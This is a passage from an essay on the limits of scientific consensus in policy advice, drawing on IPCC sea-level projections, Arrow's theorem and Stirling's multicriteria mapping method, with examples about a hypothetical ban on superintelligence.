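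They also found the problem elsewhere in the assessment. Estimates of how warming would affect the carbon cycle relied largely on models that omitted permafrost carbon, and most estimates of the cost of cutting emissions came from models that left out how climate policy can lead to cheaper technology. These omissions could bias policy, since the first understates the danger and the second probably overstates the cost of avoiding it.

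Research on the ozone layer provides a precedent. From 1974, scientists projected the layer's depletion from the chemistry of gases. Most discounted reactions on the surfaces of particles, and almost no model included them. In 1985, researchers reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica, which the neglected reactions turned out to explain. Some scientists had been concerned about these reactions earlier, but official assessments had generally played down the possibility that they mattered.

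In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen, then at NASA, attributed the caution to individual scientists. He recalled a court case in which a lawyer for car manufacturers challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that seas would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He could not, although glaciologists had told him privately that they were deeply worried. He suspected that scientists who urged caution found it easier to get research funding, and wrote that the US Department of Energy had reversed a decision to fund his own group after he published a warning in 1981.

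Hansen offered a calculation to show what the published range might be missing. If the ice sheets added 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that amount doubled every decade, they would have added about 5 metres by 2095 (1 + 2 + 4 and so on up to 256 cm). He admitted that he could not prove the ten-year doubling time, and the result depends almost entirely on it. With a doubling time of 20 years, the same starting rate would give only about half a metre.

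If he is right that scientists hold back as individuals, the critics' remedy of asking each of them for a separate view will also produce cautious answers, at least when they have to sign their names. Participants at a conference in the late 1980s told a journalist that most of those present would have said in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming was probably under way. Hansen accepted the IPCC's caution, calling it "probably a necessary characteristic" of a body that represents so many countries and scientists, and asked the US National Academy of Sciences for a separate report.

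Susan Solomon, who had helped lead the IPCC's work on physical science, and several colleagues replied to Oppenheimer's group in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), calling several of the group's statements misleading. According to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, they argued that the assessment had openly stated there was no consensus on the size of the fast ice loss. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that a qualifying sentence cannot make up for a number in a prominent table. People were already quoting 59 cm as the maximum sea-level rise without the qualification. Hansen had noticed the same thing in news reports saying the IPCC had "reduced" its predictions.

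Each side was right about part of the text, because the caveat was there but readers missed it. Their more important disagreement was about why the authors had left the number out. Hansen quotes the reason given by Richard Alley, a glaciologist and one of the lead authors: "we don't know enough to give an answer". A few years later Oppenheimer investigated the question with the anthropologist Jessica O'Reilly and Naomi Oreskes, the defender of scientific consensus. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed people involved and analysed IPCC documents. The climatologist Judith Curry published long extracts from the paper on her blog (Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*). The assessment's authors agreed that the main reason for the omission was new data that undermined the models. The way the IPCC had divided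 the chapters and assembled the writing teams added to the difficulty. Nobody interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus.

This silence is strong evidence against the claim that a committee forces its members to agree, though it doesn't settle the matter, because people do not always notice a pressure they are used to. A narrower criticism still holds. The authors would print a number only if they agreed on it, so the least understood contribution to sea-level rise had none. Other authors in the same assessment had shown that this was avoidable. Those working on climate sensitivity, where agreement was also limited, published a wide range of outcomes with probabilities, and a different working group gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the authors could have published the competing figures and pointed out the lack of consensus.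 Curry, a frequent critic of the IPCC, found no misconduct and recommended much the same.

Publishing extreme projections also has a drawback. Kopp, DeConto and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections*, found that two proposed mechanisms, the collapse of tall ice cliffs and the fracturing of ice shelves by meltwater, could greatly raise sea-level projections for high emissions after 2050. The IPCC included an alarming projection of ice-sheet collapse in its sixth assessment, and SciTechDaily reports that a team led by Dartmouth College has since judged one of the worst outcomes highly unlikely. Still, an improbable figure with a warning is more useful than no figure to an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall. Omitting every outcome on which experts disagree would be more dangerous in an assessment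 of superintelligence, because it would probably mean omitting human extinction.

### The same question, different answers

Stirling draws his evidence from energy policy, where he compared 63 studies that put a price on the damage energy technologies do to health and the environment. The studies were meant to help governments find the least harmful options, and many gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none. Yet the results of equally authoritative, peer-reviewed studies differed by many orders of magnitude. The ranges of results for different technologies overlapped so much that they could justify almost any ranking, so a minister could have cited respectable research for favouring either nuclear power or wind.

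Some of this spread comes from ethical choices, because analysts have to decide how much an early death, or an injury to someone born a century from now, should count before they can price it. Other differences are factual, such as how often reactors fail or how many people a coal plant's smoke reaches. The comparison is strong evidence against relying on any one study, but weaker evidence against consensus-seeking assessment. No panel negotiated these 63 results, and a panel that reviewed them all would have discovered the spread. The spread would count against such a panel only if its members agreed on a single ranking and published it without the range.

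Hulme argues against the belief that the same evidence leads all trained minds to the same conclusion, citing an experiment that better tests whether experts can disagree about facts alone. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave identical data to 29 teams with 61 analysts and asked whether football referees were more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that dark-skinned players had twice the odds of a red card. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

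The teams had used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league. Neither their expertise nor their prior expectations readily explained the variation in their results. Defensible technical decisions were enough to produce it, even though the teams had no dispute over values and no committee pressed them to agree. A government that had hired only one of these teams would have received a confident answer and no sign that another team might have answered differently.

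However, no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Most of the analysts could probably have agreed that the data suggest a modest association, with a typical estimate of about 1.3, and that nearly a third of the teams found no clear effect. A summary saying this would report both the consensus and the disagreement. The experiment therefore supports giving governments the results of several analyses, but it does not show that a summary of them must be misleading.

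### Three strategies for uncertain science

The second criticism, that consensus narrows the options, depends on how advisers handle uncertainty. Van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen (2010), in *Beyond consensus*, distinguish three strategies for doing so, each with its own weakness.

| Strategy | How advisers see uncertainty | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantify uncertainty | As a lack of precision | Looks for scientific certainty | Creates an illusion of certainty |
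| Build scientific consensus | As experts giving conflicting answers | Shows what experts agree on | Gives dissent too little attention |
| Be open about ignorance | As a permanent fact of life | Shows where experts disagree | Gives agreement too little attention |

Advisers who quantify uncertainty treat it as a temporary gap in knowledge. They build more elaborate models and attach ranges to the results, hoping that further research will narrow the ranges. Sometimes further research uncovers new complications instead, and some uncertainties can't be reliably quantified. Precise figures from a complicated model can then suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

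When experts contradict one another, the second strategy is to have a multidisciplinary panel compare their results. Officials then treat the panel's agreed findings as a stand-in for the truth. Van der Sluijs and colleagues object that the dissent left out of such findings is often what a policymaker most needs to know. As far as they could tell, IPCC authors follow the rule on recording dissent in the chapters, but the summaries don't show where the dissent lies, so a minister would have to read the entire assessment to find it. Climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change becomes abrupt, also get less prominence than their possible consequences deserve, because scientists cannot yet agree on how severe many of them would be. Governments will not consider policies for dangers they never hear about.

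Under the third strategy, advisers accept that several interpretations may still be tenable when the decision is due, and look for a policy that would work reasonably well under any of them. A coastal town that cannot tell whether the sea will rise by half a metre or by two metres might build a low wall on foundations strong enough to carry a higher one. If a panel had agreed on a single best estimate, the town would have had no reason to pay for the stronger foundations.

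The strategies can be combined. Van der Sluijs and colleagues note that the IPCC, while seeking agreement, already reports numerical ranges and increasingly rates how well scientists understand a figure. They criticize its emphasis on agreement and recommend openness as a complement to the existing approach.

### The Dutch climate debate

Van der Sluijs and colleagues support their argument with two decades of parliamentary debates in the Netherlands. Members from across the political spectrum repeatedly asked about the uncertainties in climate science. Ministers consistently acknowledged them but said they based their policy on the IPCC's reports and the precautionary principle. For a long time this approach worked, and the main parties broadly agreed on climate policy.

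The drawback, on this account, was that the political argument moved into the science. A member who thought the policy too expensive, or who disliked the government's idea of a good economy, could be answered with an IPCC report. Opponents could influence policy more effectively by challenging the science than by challenging the government's priorities, so they magnified the uncertainties and mistakes in the science. Shortly before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, hackers published emails between climate scientists (the "Climategate" affair). Soon afterwards, critics found errors in the 2007 assessment, including one about Himalayan glaciers, and the errors became front-page news. The Dutch government then ordered an evaluation of the errors, which again treated a political dispute as a problem of scientific quality.

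The account is plausible, but it concerns one country and the evidence of causation is thin. Van der Sluijs and colleagues themselves mention the United States, where the panel's reports never settled the political dispute and climate policy remained deadlocked. If science became a subject of political conflict in both countries, reliance on consensus may not have been the cause. Manufactured doubt could explain much of the conflict in either country. Many governments would also gladly accept twenty years of stable policy, even with the conflict over science that the Dutch experienced.

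The critics do identify a risk that grows as policy depends more on a scientific finding. Dutch ministers chose to rest their policy on the IPCC, but they could have defended it on moral grounds, as van der Sluijs and colleagues recommend. Under the lifting condition, the ban could not end without the scientific finding, so the scientists would probably face more pressure.

### What a consensus leaves undecided

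In *Beyond counting climate consensus*, Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues criticise surveys that quantify scientific agreement. In the best known, published in 2013, John Cook and his team found that 97.1% of the papers that took a position on the cause of global warming attributed it to humans. About two-thirds of the abstracts took no position. The team also re-rated 894 papers from an earlier count by Oreskes and classed 28% as endorsing the consensus, compared with the 75% she had reported. The figures differed because she had assumed that papers on the effects of warming, or on how to limit it, implicitly accepted that humans were causing it. Neither count found a paper in that sample that rejected human-caused warming, so the disagreement was over method, but it gave opponents something to dispute in public.

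Pearce and colleagues' larger objection is that such numbers don't settle which policy to choose. A government that accepts that humans are warming the planet must still decide whether to tax fuel, build reactors or redesign cities. They also argue that defining the problem as one of carbon emissions has drawn attention to technical remedies and away from broader proposals for social and economic change.

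Their examples are meant to show that consensus and policy are only loosely connected. Before the negotiations on the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, few people expected an ambitious treaty, despite claims that scientists agreed on the long-term danger. Expectations changed after scientists discovered the ozone hole and large chemical companies and the European Community reversed their positions. Rick Perry did not accept the consensus on climate change, but as governor he made Texas the leading American producer of wind power. These cases are consistent with the 27-country experiment, in which learning that 97% of climate scientists agreed hardly changed people's support for public action.

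They show that governments can act without a consensus and fail to act with one, but they don't show the stronger claim that consensus removes options from consideration. Beck and Mahony come closer to supporting that claim in *The IPCC and the new map of science and politics*. They argue that the IPCC's assessments can bring some policy options into consideration while obscuring others, and they discuss technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Many of the modelled pathways for keeping warming below 2 °C assumed that countries would use these technologies on a vast scale later in the century, though nobody had yet done so. An official comparing the pathways could easily have mistaken large-scale removal for an established option. But the modellers' assumptions produced this effect, and an assessment that recorded every expert's view of the same pathways might have reproduced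 it.

Stirling worries about lost options because technological choices tend to reinforce themselves. Societies cannot pursue every path fully, and an early favourite can crowd out its rivals, as happened with the QWERTY keyboard, VHS tape and light-water nuclear reactors. If experts assess only the technology that somebody already wants to build, its alternatives may be gone before anyone compares them. The policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, whom Hulme quotes, thinks scientists would serve politics better if they "articulated the broadest set of plausible interpretations, options and perspectives". This asks a lot of scientists, who are trained to interpret evidence and have no special skill in inventing policies. The proposal is most persuasive when scientists are asked too narrow a question. A panel asked only whether superintelligence can be safe would not need to compare it with less general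 systems that might deliver many of the same benefits.

### Several questions about safety

Experts who seem to disagree about safety may be answering different questions. Stirling lists several that regulators tend to treat as one: what is best, what is safest, whether something is safe, whether it is tolerable, and whether it is worse than what people have now.

A hypothetical new pesticide would kill about two farm workers a year. The product it replaces kills ten, and weeding by machine would kill nobody but would raise the price of food. Every expert accepts these figures. Most would say the pesticide is not safe. It is clearly safer than the current product but less safe than machine weeding. Whether two deaths a year are tolerable depends on how important cheaper food is and on whether the workers had any say in the decision. A committee told to agree on whether the pesticide is "safe"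 could argue for months even if its members agreed on all the facts.

The condition for lifting the ban has the same problem. Experts who all believed that a superintelligence carried a 1% chance of catastrophe could still disagree about whether it would be built "safely", because the Statement sets no acceptable level of risk. If a rival country seemed close to building a less controllable system, some experts might compare the project's risk with that of the rival system, and others with the risk of not building superintelligence at all.

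A consensus-seeking panel could avoid much of this confusion by agreeing on the question before it started work. Miller's requirement that the parties share their standards would have the same effect. But the choice of question would still favour some policies over others, and scientists have no particular authority to make that choice. For example, a panel that asks whether one product is safe can ignore the alternatives it would have to examine if it asked what is safest.

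### The argument from Arrow's theorem

Stirling also argues, more ambitiously, that when people frame a problem differently, logic doesn't guarantee that scientific analysis will lead to a unique policy answer. He bases this on Nobel-winning work in rational choice, presumably the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. He concludes that definitive science-based decisions are "a fundamental contradiction in terms".

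Arrow considered rules for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. The group ranking has to be complete and consistent, so that if the group places A above B and B above C, it also places A above C. He set four further conditions:

- The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks A above B, the group must do so too.
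- The group's ordering of A and B may depend only on how the individuals order those two.
- No single person's preferences may always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions. Majority voting shows how the trouble arises. Suppose three advisers rank three policies on superintelligence:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | Keep the ban | Allow one supervised project | Lift the ban |
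| Adviser 2 | Allow one supervised project | Lift the ban | Keep the ban |
| Adviser 3 | Lift the ban | Keep the ban | Allow one supervised project |

Two of the three prefer keeping the ban over a supervised project, and two prefer a supervised project over lifting the ban. But two also prefer lifting the ban over keeping it. The majority's preferences run in a circle, so whichever policy the group adopted, two members would prefer one of the others.

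Arrow's theorem is a good reason to doubt that experts can calculate the right policy by adding up their preferences, but it does not establish the contradiction that Stirling infers. Arrow showed that no rule succeeds for every possible set of rankings. Experts may still agree easily in many actual cases, such as when all three advisers put the same policy first. They may also change their rankings after hearing one another's reasons.

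More importantly, Arrow's proof is about preferences, so it doesn't rule out agreement among experts on facts or on a probability. Whether a model obeyed a shutdown command in 990 out of 1,000 trials, for example, is a factual question, and evidence can bring people with very different preferences to the same answer.

Philosophers have found a related problem that does affect factual judgements. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure meeting a few reasonable conditions can guarantee consistent group judgements on connected claims. Suppose three experts agree that a system is controllable only if both its off-switch and its training method work, and that the two together would be enough:

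| | Off-switch works | Training method works | System is controllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A panel that voted on its report sentence by sentence could publish this contradiction, and one that voted only on the conclusion would hide the reasons behind that conclusion. This gives critics a better argument than Arrow's theorem for recording how each expert reached a conclusion. Further evidence about the off-switch could still bring all three to agree.

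### Choosing which disagreements to report

Critics such as van der Sluijs and colleagues admit that uncertainty and minority views may take up so much attention that people forget what most scientists agree on. Their own article illustrates this danger. They think the IPCC's summaries neglect several disputes, including one over the role of humans compared with that of the sun in recent climate trends. But by 2007 the panel's authors had very high confidence that human activities had warmed the planet, so a summary that gave the solar explanation equal space would have misled more readers than it informed.

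Somebody therefore has to decide which minority views to report. Sarewitz wants the interpretations to be "plausible" and Stirling wants them to be "reasonable", while *Should We Aim for Consensus?* refers to a "non-dismissible minority". Each of these terms implies a judgement that most participants must accept, so even a plural assessment needs some consensus about which views to include. People who manufacture doubt would try to influence that decision. Under a ban on superintelligence, a developer that could not persuade most experts might settle for getting its optimistic interpretation listed as reasonable.

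Hulme makes the best case for accepting this drawback. He reports the argument that officially recognised minority views can strengthen the authority of science, because they show that the procedure was fair. He also compares assessments with courts and parliaments, whose decisions have authority even when they are not unanimous. Judges on many courts publish dissenting opinions, which later courts sometimes adopt. But the court still issues a ruling, so the comparison supports publishing dissent alongside a verdict, not withholding the verdict. Stirling concedes that plural advice is no panacea and cannot remove the effects of power or group dynamics, but he expects it to make them easier to see.

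### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these criticisms would apply even if everyone had the same values. Committee members can hide their doubts about a purely factual finding, and authors can stay too close to an old estimate of a physical quantity. The sea-level authors left out a number because they did not understand the ice, and the football analysts handled the data differently. An assessment body could address these problems and still issue collective findings. It could collect independent estimates before its members met, publish the whole range, and record minority views in the summary as well as in the chapters. Better measurements would also help by leaving experts less room to differ.

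The objections about safety questions and the ranking of policies depend on people wanting different things. If all members of a panel cared equally about the same outcomes and accepted the same level of risk, they would mean the same thing by "safe", and Arrow's theorem would pose no problem for their ranking of policies. The Dutch argument also assumes conflicting interests, because people who wanted the same policy would have no reason to fight over the science. The energy studies belong partly in each group, since their results depended on accident rates as well as on the price put on a life.

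More research cannot settle the disputes about values. Even if a panel agreed on the probability that a superintelligence would escape human control, someone would still have to decide how low that probability must be before building the system counts as safe. The panel's expertise in computer science would not qualify it to make that decision for everyone else.

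## How plural mapping works

Experts cannot decide for everyone how much risk is acceptable, but they can show what follows from different answers. Plural mapping refers to methods that record several appraisals and compare them without merging them into one. Stirling's own method is multicriteria mapping (MCM). In a typical project, an interviewer helps one participant at a time, often a specialist or someone from an interested organisation, score policy options against their own criteria. Software then charts how well each option does overall for that participant. Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, describe the purpose as exploring how the picture changes with the point of view, and warn that using MCM only to calculate one final answer works against that purpose.

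### From options to weights

A project starts from a focal goal, an aim broad enough for people on every side to share. For superintelligence, the goal might be "How can society gain the most from advanced AI while avoiding its dangers?" The question "How can developers build superintelligence safely?" would be too narrow, because it assumes that somebody should build it. The research team then defines a few core options that every participant must appraise, so that the appraisals are comparable. Coburn and colleagues suggest no more than six when the participants are not specialists. Participants may add their own options at any time.

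Next, participants choose their criteria, the factors they use to judge one option better or worse than another. Coburn and colleagues advise teams not to supply criteria in advance, because even optional suggestions can steer people. A participant usually starts with three or four and can manage about twelve. The criteria should not overlap, or the same effect will be counted twice. For example, someone who lists both the cost to industry and the cost to society must exclude industry from the second.

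Scoring takes 60 to 90 minutes of an interview that usually lasts about two hours. The participant gives each option a pessimistic and an optimistic score on each criterion. The two may differ because she lacks information, because performance depends on circumstances, or because she could reasonably have made a different assumption. The interviewer writes down the reasons, and the software prompts for notes on the highest and lowest scores before it moves on to the next criterion. Coburn and colleagues consider these notes at least as important as the numbers.

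If a participant asks how bad the pessimistic case should be, the interviewer replies that it should be one she considers reasonably likely. This could be a serious limitation when the topic is superintelligence. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 2% might leave it out of her range, and the chart would then omit the outcome she fears most, much as the IPCC's 2007 table omitted rapid ice loss. Readers could learn about that fear only from her notes.

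Finally, the participant weights the criteria. A weight expresses how much the difference between the best and worst scores on a criterion matters to her, not how much she cares about the subject in general. She may value public health above money and still give cost the greater weight, if the options differ by billions of pounds in cost but hardly at all in their effects on health.

The participant then sees the overall results and can adjust the weights until the chart reflects her view. Blanco-Gutiérrez, Varela-Ortega and Manners (2020), in *Evaluating Animal-Based Foods and Plant-Based Alternatives*, count this immediate feedback among the method's advantages because it helps people understand and revise their answers. It also lets them work backwards from the result they want. Participants are supposed to change scores only for a substantive reason. An interviewer who suspects manipulation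 asks for the reason and records the suspicion in a separate file after the interview, but does not stop the participant from making the change.

### The calculation

The software combines a participant's scores in a weighted sum. For option *i*, the overall result *r* is:

*rᵢ* = Σⱼ *wⱼ* × *sᵢⱼ*

Here *sᵢⱼ* is the option's score on criterion *j*, and *wⱼ* is that criterion's share of the total weight. The software calculates the sum once with the pessimistic scores and once with the optimistic ones, which gives each option a range. Coburn and colleagues call *r* a rank, although it is an amount, not a position in a list.

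The scores in this sum are not quite the ones the participant gave. As an annex to the manual shows, the software first rescales them:

*sᵢⱼ* = (*Pᵢⱼ* − *Cⱼ*min) ÷ (*Cⱼ*max − *Cⱼ*min)

*P* is the original score, and *C*min and *C*max are the lowest and highest scores the participant gave any option on that criterion. The worst score becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, so participants can score one criterion out of 10 and another out of 100 without distorting the result.

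An invented example shows how this works. Two appraisers consider whether to keep a ban on superintelligence or lift it for developers that hold a licence. They use the same two criteria and give identical scores out of 100:

| | Avoiding catastrophe | Gaining benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ban | 70–90 | 10–30 |
| Lift it under licence | 20–70 | 60–90 |

The first appraiser gives avoiding catastrophe 80% of the weight and benefits 20%. The second gives them 40% and 60%. Without rescaling, the ban's pessimistic result for the first appraiser would be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58. With rescaling, the ban's 70 on catastrophe becomes (70 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or 0.71, and its 10 on benefits becomes 0, because no score on that criterion is lower. The sum is then 0.8 × 0.71 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.57, or 57 out of 100. The other results follow in the same way:

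| | Ban, simple sum | Licence, simple sum | Ban, rescaled | Licence, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First appraiser (80/20) | 58–78 | 28–74 | 57–85 | 13–77 |
| Second appraiser (40/60) | 34–54 | 44–82 | 29–55 | 38–89 |
| Average of the two midpoints | 56 | 57 | 56 | 54 |

With either calculation, the first appraiser leans towards the ban and the second towards the licence. Each appraiser's ranges for the two options overlap, so each accepts that the other option might turn out better. If a committee of the two published their average scores, it would tell ministers that the options are nearly tied, which neither appraiser believes. The order of the averages also depends on the calculation, since the licence is one point ahead in the simple sum and two points behind after rescaling.

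The separate results are more useful. The appraisers agree on every score and disagree only about weights. On the rescaled scores, the ban has the higher midpoint whenever avoiding catastrophe gets more than about 58% of the weight. A minister who knew this could see that she had to choose between priorities, and that more research would help only if it changed the scores.

The weighted sum also gives an option credit for doing well on one criterion whatever happens on the others. This weakness matters more for superintelligence than for most subjects, because nobody would enjoy the benefits of superintelligence after a catastrophe that killed everyone. In the first appraiser's pessimistic case, all 13 of the licence's points come from benefits. Coburn and colleagues consider such dependencies between criteria rare and recommend handling large ones by stating an assumption, for example that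 the benefits score applies only if no catastrophe occurs. Stating the assumption makes the score clearer, but the sum would still count the benefits.

### Comparing perspectives

After the interviews, an analyst groups participants who share a background or viewpoint into "perspectives" and examines each group's appraisals together. The team recruits with provisional groups in mind and tries out others later. If all the industry participants rank the options alike, "industry" is a useful perspective. If their rankings differ according to how soon they expect superintelligence, the analyst should probably group people by their forecasts instead.

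The software can chart either each group's average range or its extremes. If the invented appraisers formed one group, the extremes would run from 29 to 85 for the ban and from 13 to 89 for the licence. The manual's glossary measures disagreement within a group by the distance between these extremes. The annex, however, gives a formula that subtracts the average pessimistic result from the average optimistic one. This gives the average width of the participants' own ranges, which measures how unsure they are individually rather than how far apart they are. The extremes are a better guide to disagreement within a group, and each participant's chart is better still.

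### Options ruled out on principle

Some participants will not trade a criterion off against others under any circumstances. MCM lets them treat it as a principle. The participant marks each option as acceptable or unacceptable under the principle and explains why. A single "unacceptable" rules the option out of her final results, and the chart marks it with a red symbol.

A principle can also set a threshold. A participant might reject any option with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing human extinction, then use an ordinary criterion to compare the options that pass. This would solve the problem of counting benefits that nobody survives to enjoy. If the first appraiser adopted that principle and thought the licence failed it, they would reject the licence however highly it scored on benefits.

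Coburn and colleagues expect economists to object that such absolute judgements are irrational. They reply by comparing them to the order of words in a dictionary, where a word beginning with A comes before one beginning with B, whatever letters follow. Similarly, a person can consistently hold that no amount of profit makes up for torture. Participants who hold several principles rank them by importance.

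A principle rules out an option only in the appraisal of the person who holds it, so it does not veto the option for the group. Another participant might rule out the ban because he thinks governments have no right to forbid research. A map containing both appraisals would show that neither option was acceptable to everyone. A group average would hide this because a refusal has no numerical value.

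### The 1999 study of genetically modified crops

Stirling first used the full method during Britain's dispute over genetically modified (GM) food. In *Rethinking risk* (1999), he and Sue Mayer, of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, mapped opinions on growing GM oilseed rape. The food company Unilever paid for the work, and a round table of groups with widely different views oversaw it. The 12 participants came from universities, government advisory bodies, industry and public-interest groups.

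Every participant appraised organic farming, integrated pest management (which limits pesticide use), conventional intensive farming, and GM crops under three systems of control. Together they added 18 other strategies and defined 117 criteria. Official procedures for approving GM crops left out some of each participant's criteria, including those of participants from government and industry. Stirling and Mayer conclude more generally, in *A novel approach to the appraisal of technological risk*, that regulators neglect many possible effects of a technology.

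Organic farming did better than the GM strategies on environmental criteria across a wide range of perspectives. It also tended to do best overall, although participants disagreed more about that. Only the government advisers preferred voluntary controls on GM crops, which were government policy at the time, to legal ones. Asking only whether a GM crop was acceptable would not have produced these findings.

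The ranges also showed some common ground. In one industry participant's results, organic farming might do as well as any GM option. One opponent of GM crops conceded that some GM strategies at their best might match some non-GM strategies at their worst. Participants on all sides also saw value in a mixture of strategies.

The study's most important finding for a dispute over superintelligence is probably that participants disagreed mainly over which issues to consider and how to define and measure them. Different weights and different views of the technical uncertainties each explained only part of the disagreement. The ban-or-licence example, in which two people agree on everything except the weights, is therefore easier than most real cases. If one expert's criteria include the loss of jobs and another's do not, no adjustment of weights will make their appraisals match.

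A sample of twelve people is too small to show how common any of these views were. The study also included no ordinary members of the public and little discussion between participants. Its results are better evidence that several coherent positions existed than that organic farming was the best choice.

According to Stirling, several civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" in making policy. He says that when he eventually presented them to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, she reacted very positively and quickly saw the value of having the alternative views laid out. He concludes that the obstacle was the people around the minister. This report has only his account of these conversations, and he had an interest in the method's success. He also doesn't mention any decision that Mowlam based on the results, so the episode is evidence that a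 minister could understand a plural map, but it doesn't show that she used it to make policy.

### The 2003 GM science review

Four years later the British government tried something closer to an ordinary assessment. Its chief scientific adviser, David King, chaired a panel that reviewed the science of GM crops and food. The Independent described the panel as 24 senior scientists, some openly for the technology and some against. Slides from the Foundation for Science and Technology (2003) list members from the biotechnology companies Monsanto and Syngenta alongside Stirling, conservation scientists and an ethicist. The panel took evidence from the public through meetings and a website.

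The panel considered 600 scientific papers and 17 topics, many of which the public had raised, according to BioWorld. Its 300-page report broadly favoured the GM crops already in use but recommended judging each new one separately. King explained that scientists could not give "blanket assurances on safety" because GM was not a single technology. The panel was most concerned about the effect on farmland and wildlife, where it found gaps in knowledge that would grow as developers introduced more kinds of plants.

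Stirling believes that the panel's openness about divergent views helped supporters and critics of GM crops work together, because neither side had to fear losing outright. Pete Riley, a Friends of the Earth campaigner against GM crops, partly confirms this impression. He told Times Higher Education, in *Leifert walkout is 'premature'*, that King had handled the divergent views "reasonably well".

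But the members still had to agree on a text. Ten days before publication, The Independent reported that they were struggling to settle on a headline message. The final report was unanimous, as the same newspaper noted in *The GM plot*, but one panellist, Carlo Leifert, had resigned, which may have made unanimity easier to reach. The review was therefore a consensus-seeking assessment that made room for disagreement, much like the deliberative acceptance that Beatty and Moore recommend. It shows that the two approaches can be combined, but is weaker evidence for withholding collective findings altogether.

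Some readers drew a verdict from the report anyway. The Times Higher Education's *Leader* (2003) answered yes to one question, whether GM food was safe. This is compatible with the panel's refusal to approve or reject the technology, because the panel could be confident about the food people were already eating without approving every future crop. However, a newspaper that reduced a report on superintelligence to its most reassuring answer could mislead people badly.

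Openness did not protect the panel from pressure either. Someone outside it secretly contacted a senior official at a major research funder and disparaged Stirling's work because of his sceptical position on the panel. Stirling told King, who informed the other members, and the minutes recorded the attempt. King said he "abhorred" any effort to undermine Stirling's professional standing. As of 2010, Stirling knew of no attempt to repeat the panel's experiment with plural advice.

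### Four other methods

Deliberative mapping adds members of the public to the process. Organisers recruit citizens from varied backgrounds, for example through a stratified sample, and divide them into groups, as the STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes* explains. According to Involve's *Deliberative mapping*, the citizens and a panel of specialists first consider the issue separately, then report back to each other. Burgess, Stirling and colleagues stress in *Deliberative Mapping* that citizens and specialists take part in the same appraisal, so their results are comparable.

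Deliberative mapping can show where citizens and specialists rank the same options differently, and whether either group changes its rankings after hearing from the other. An early project dealt with the shortage of kidneys for transplant, and a later one with geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). Because lifting the ban requires public support as well as scientific agreement, deliberative mapping would suit it better than interviews with experts alone. But a few citizens' groups could not measure how much of the public supports lifting the ban, so the organisers would still need a poll or a vote.

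Q-method, which the psychologist William Stephenson devised in the 1930s, looks for shared patterns of opinion. Each participant sorts a set of statements by how much she agrees with each. Researchers then use statistics to find people who sorted them similarly. The University of Sussex's *Multi Criteria Mapping* recommends the method for revealing different positions within communities such as scientists or farmers.

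In MCM the analyst groups the participants, but in Q-method the groups come from how participants sort statements that the researcher has chosen. Q-method might show that a safety researcher at an AI company has more in common with an academic critic than with her own managers. It would not show which policy either of them preferred or how that policy scored on different criteria, but researchers could use it to decide whom to invite to an MCM project.

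Expert elicitation asks specialists individually for numbers, usually probabilities or ranges, about a precisely defined quantity. In a well-known version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, organisers first test the experts on questions whose answers the organisers already know. They then give more weight to experts whose ranges were accurate and informative. Neither MCM nor Q-method checks whether a participant's confidence is justified in this way. The check is hardest to apply where governments most need it, because an expert who accurately predicts next year's computing costs may have no special insight into whether people could control a superintelligence. Surveys of AI researchers also collect individual estimates, but usually without this kind of testing.

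A minority report accompanies a collective finding and explains why some members reject it. Unlike a map, it makes clear what the majority concluded. It also identifies the exact step in the argument that the dissenters do not accept, such as the claim that tests on present-day models apply to more capable ones. But because it responds to the majority's text, it is unlikely to mention options that the committee never considered. The members who disagree must also be willing to do so publicly.

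### Cost, control and balance

MCM takes a lot of researchers' time per participant. In the 1999 study, two researchers spent about six person-months, spread over 15 months, mapping the views of 12 people. At the same rate, a project with 100 experts would need about 50 person-months, or just over four years of one researcher's time. This is modest next to an IPCC assessment with hundreds of authors, and a larger team could work faster. Delay may be the greater problem, because Coburn and colleagues describe each appraisal as a snapshot, and in AI an appraisal more than a year old might refer to systems that developers had already replaced. A team could keep a map current by repeating short interviews, but only if busy experts agreed to take part again.

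A more serious objection is that whoever chooses the options and participants can influence the result. Coburn and colleagues admit that fixing the core options compromises the principle of leaving participants in charge. Stirling (2019), in *Towards a more convivial politics of science*, complains that powerful interests reduce debates about AI and other technologies to how fast to proceed, when people should also ask which way to go or whether to proceed at all. An MCM project that offered only fast and slow routes to superintelligence would have the same fault.

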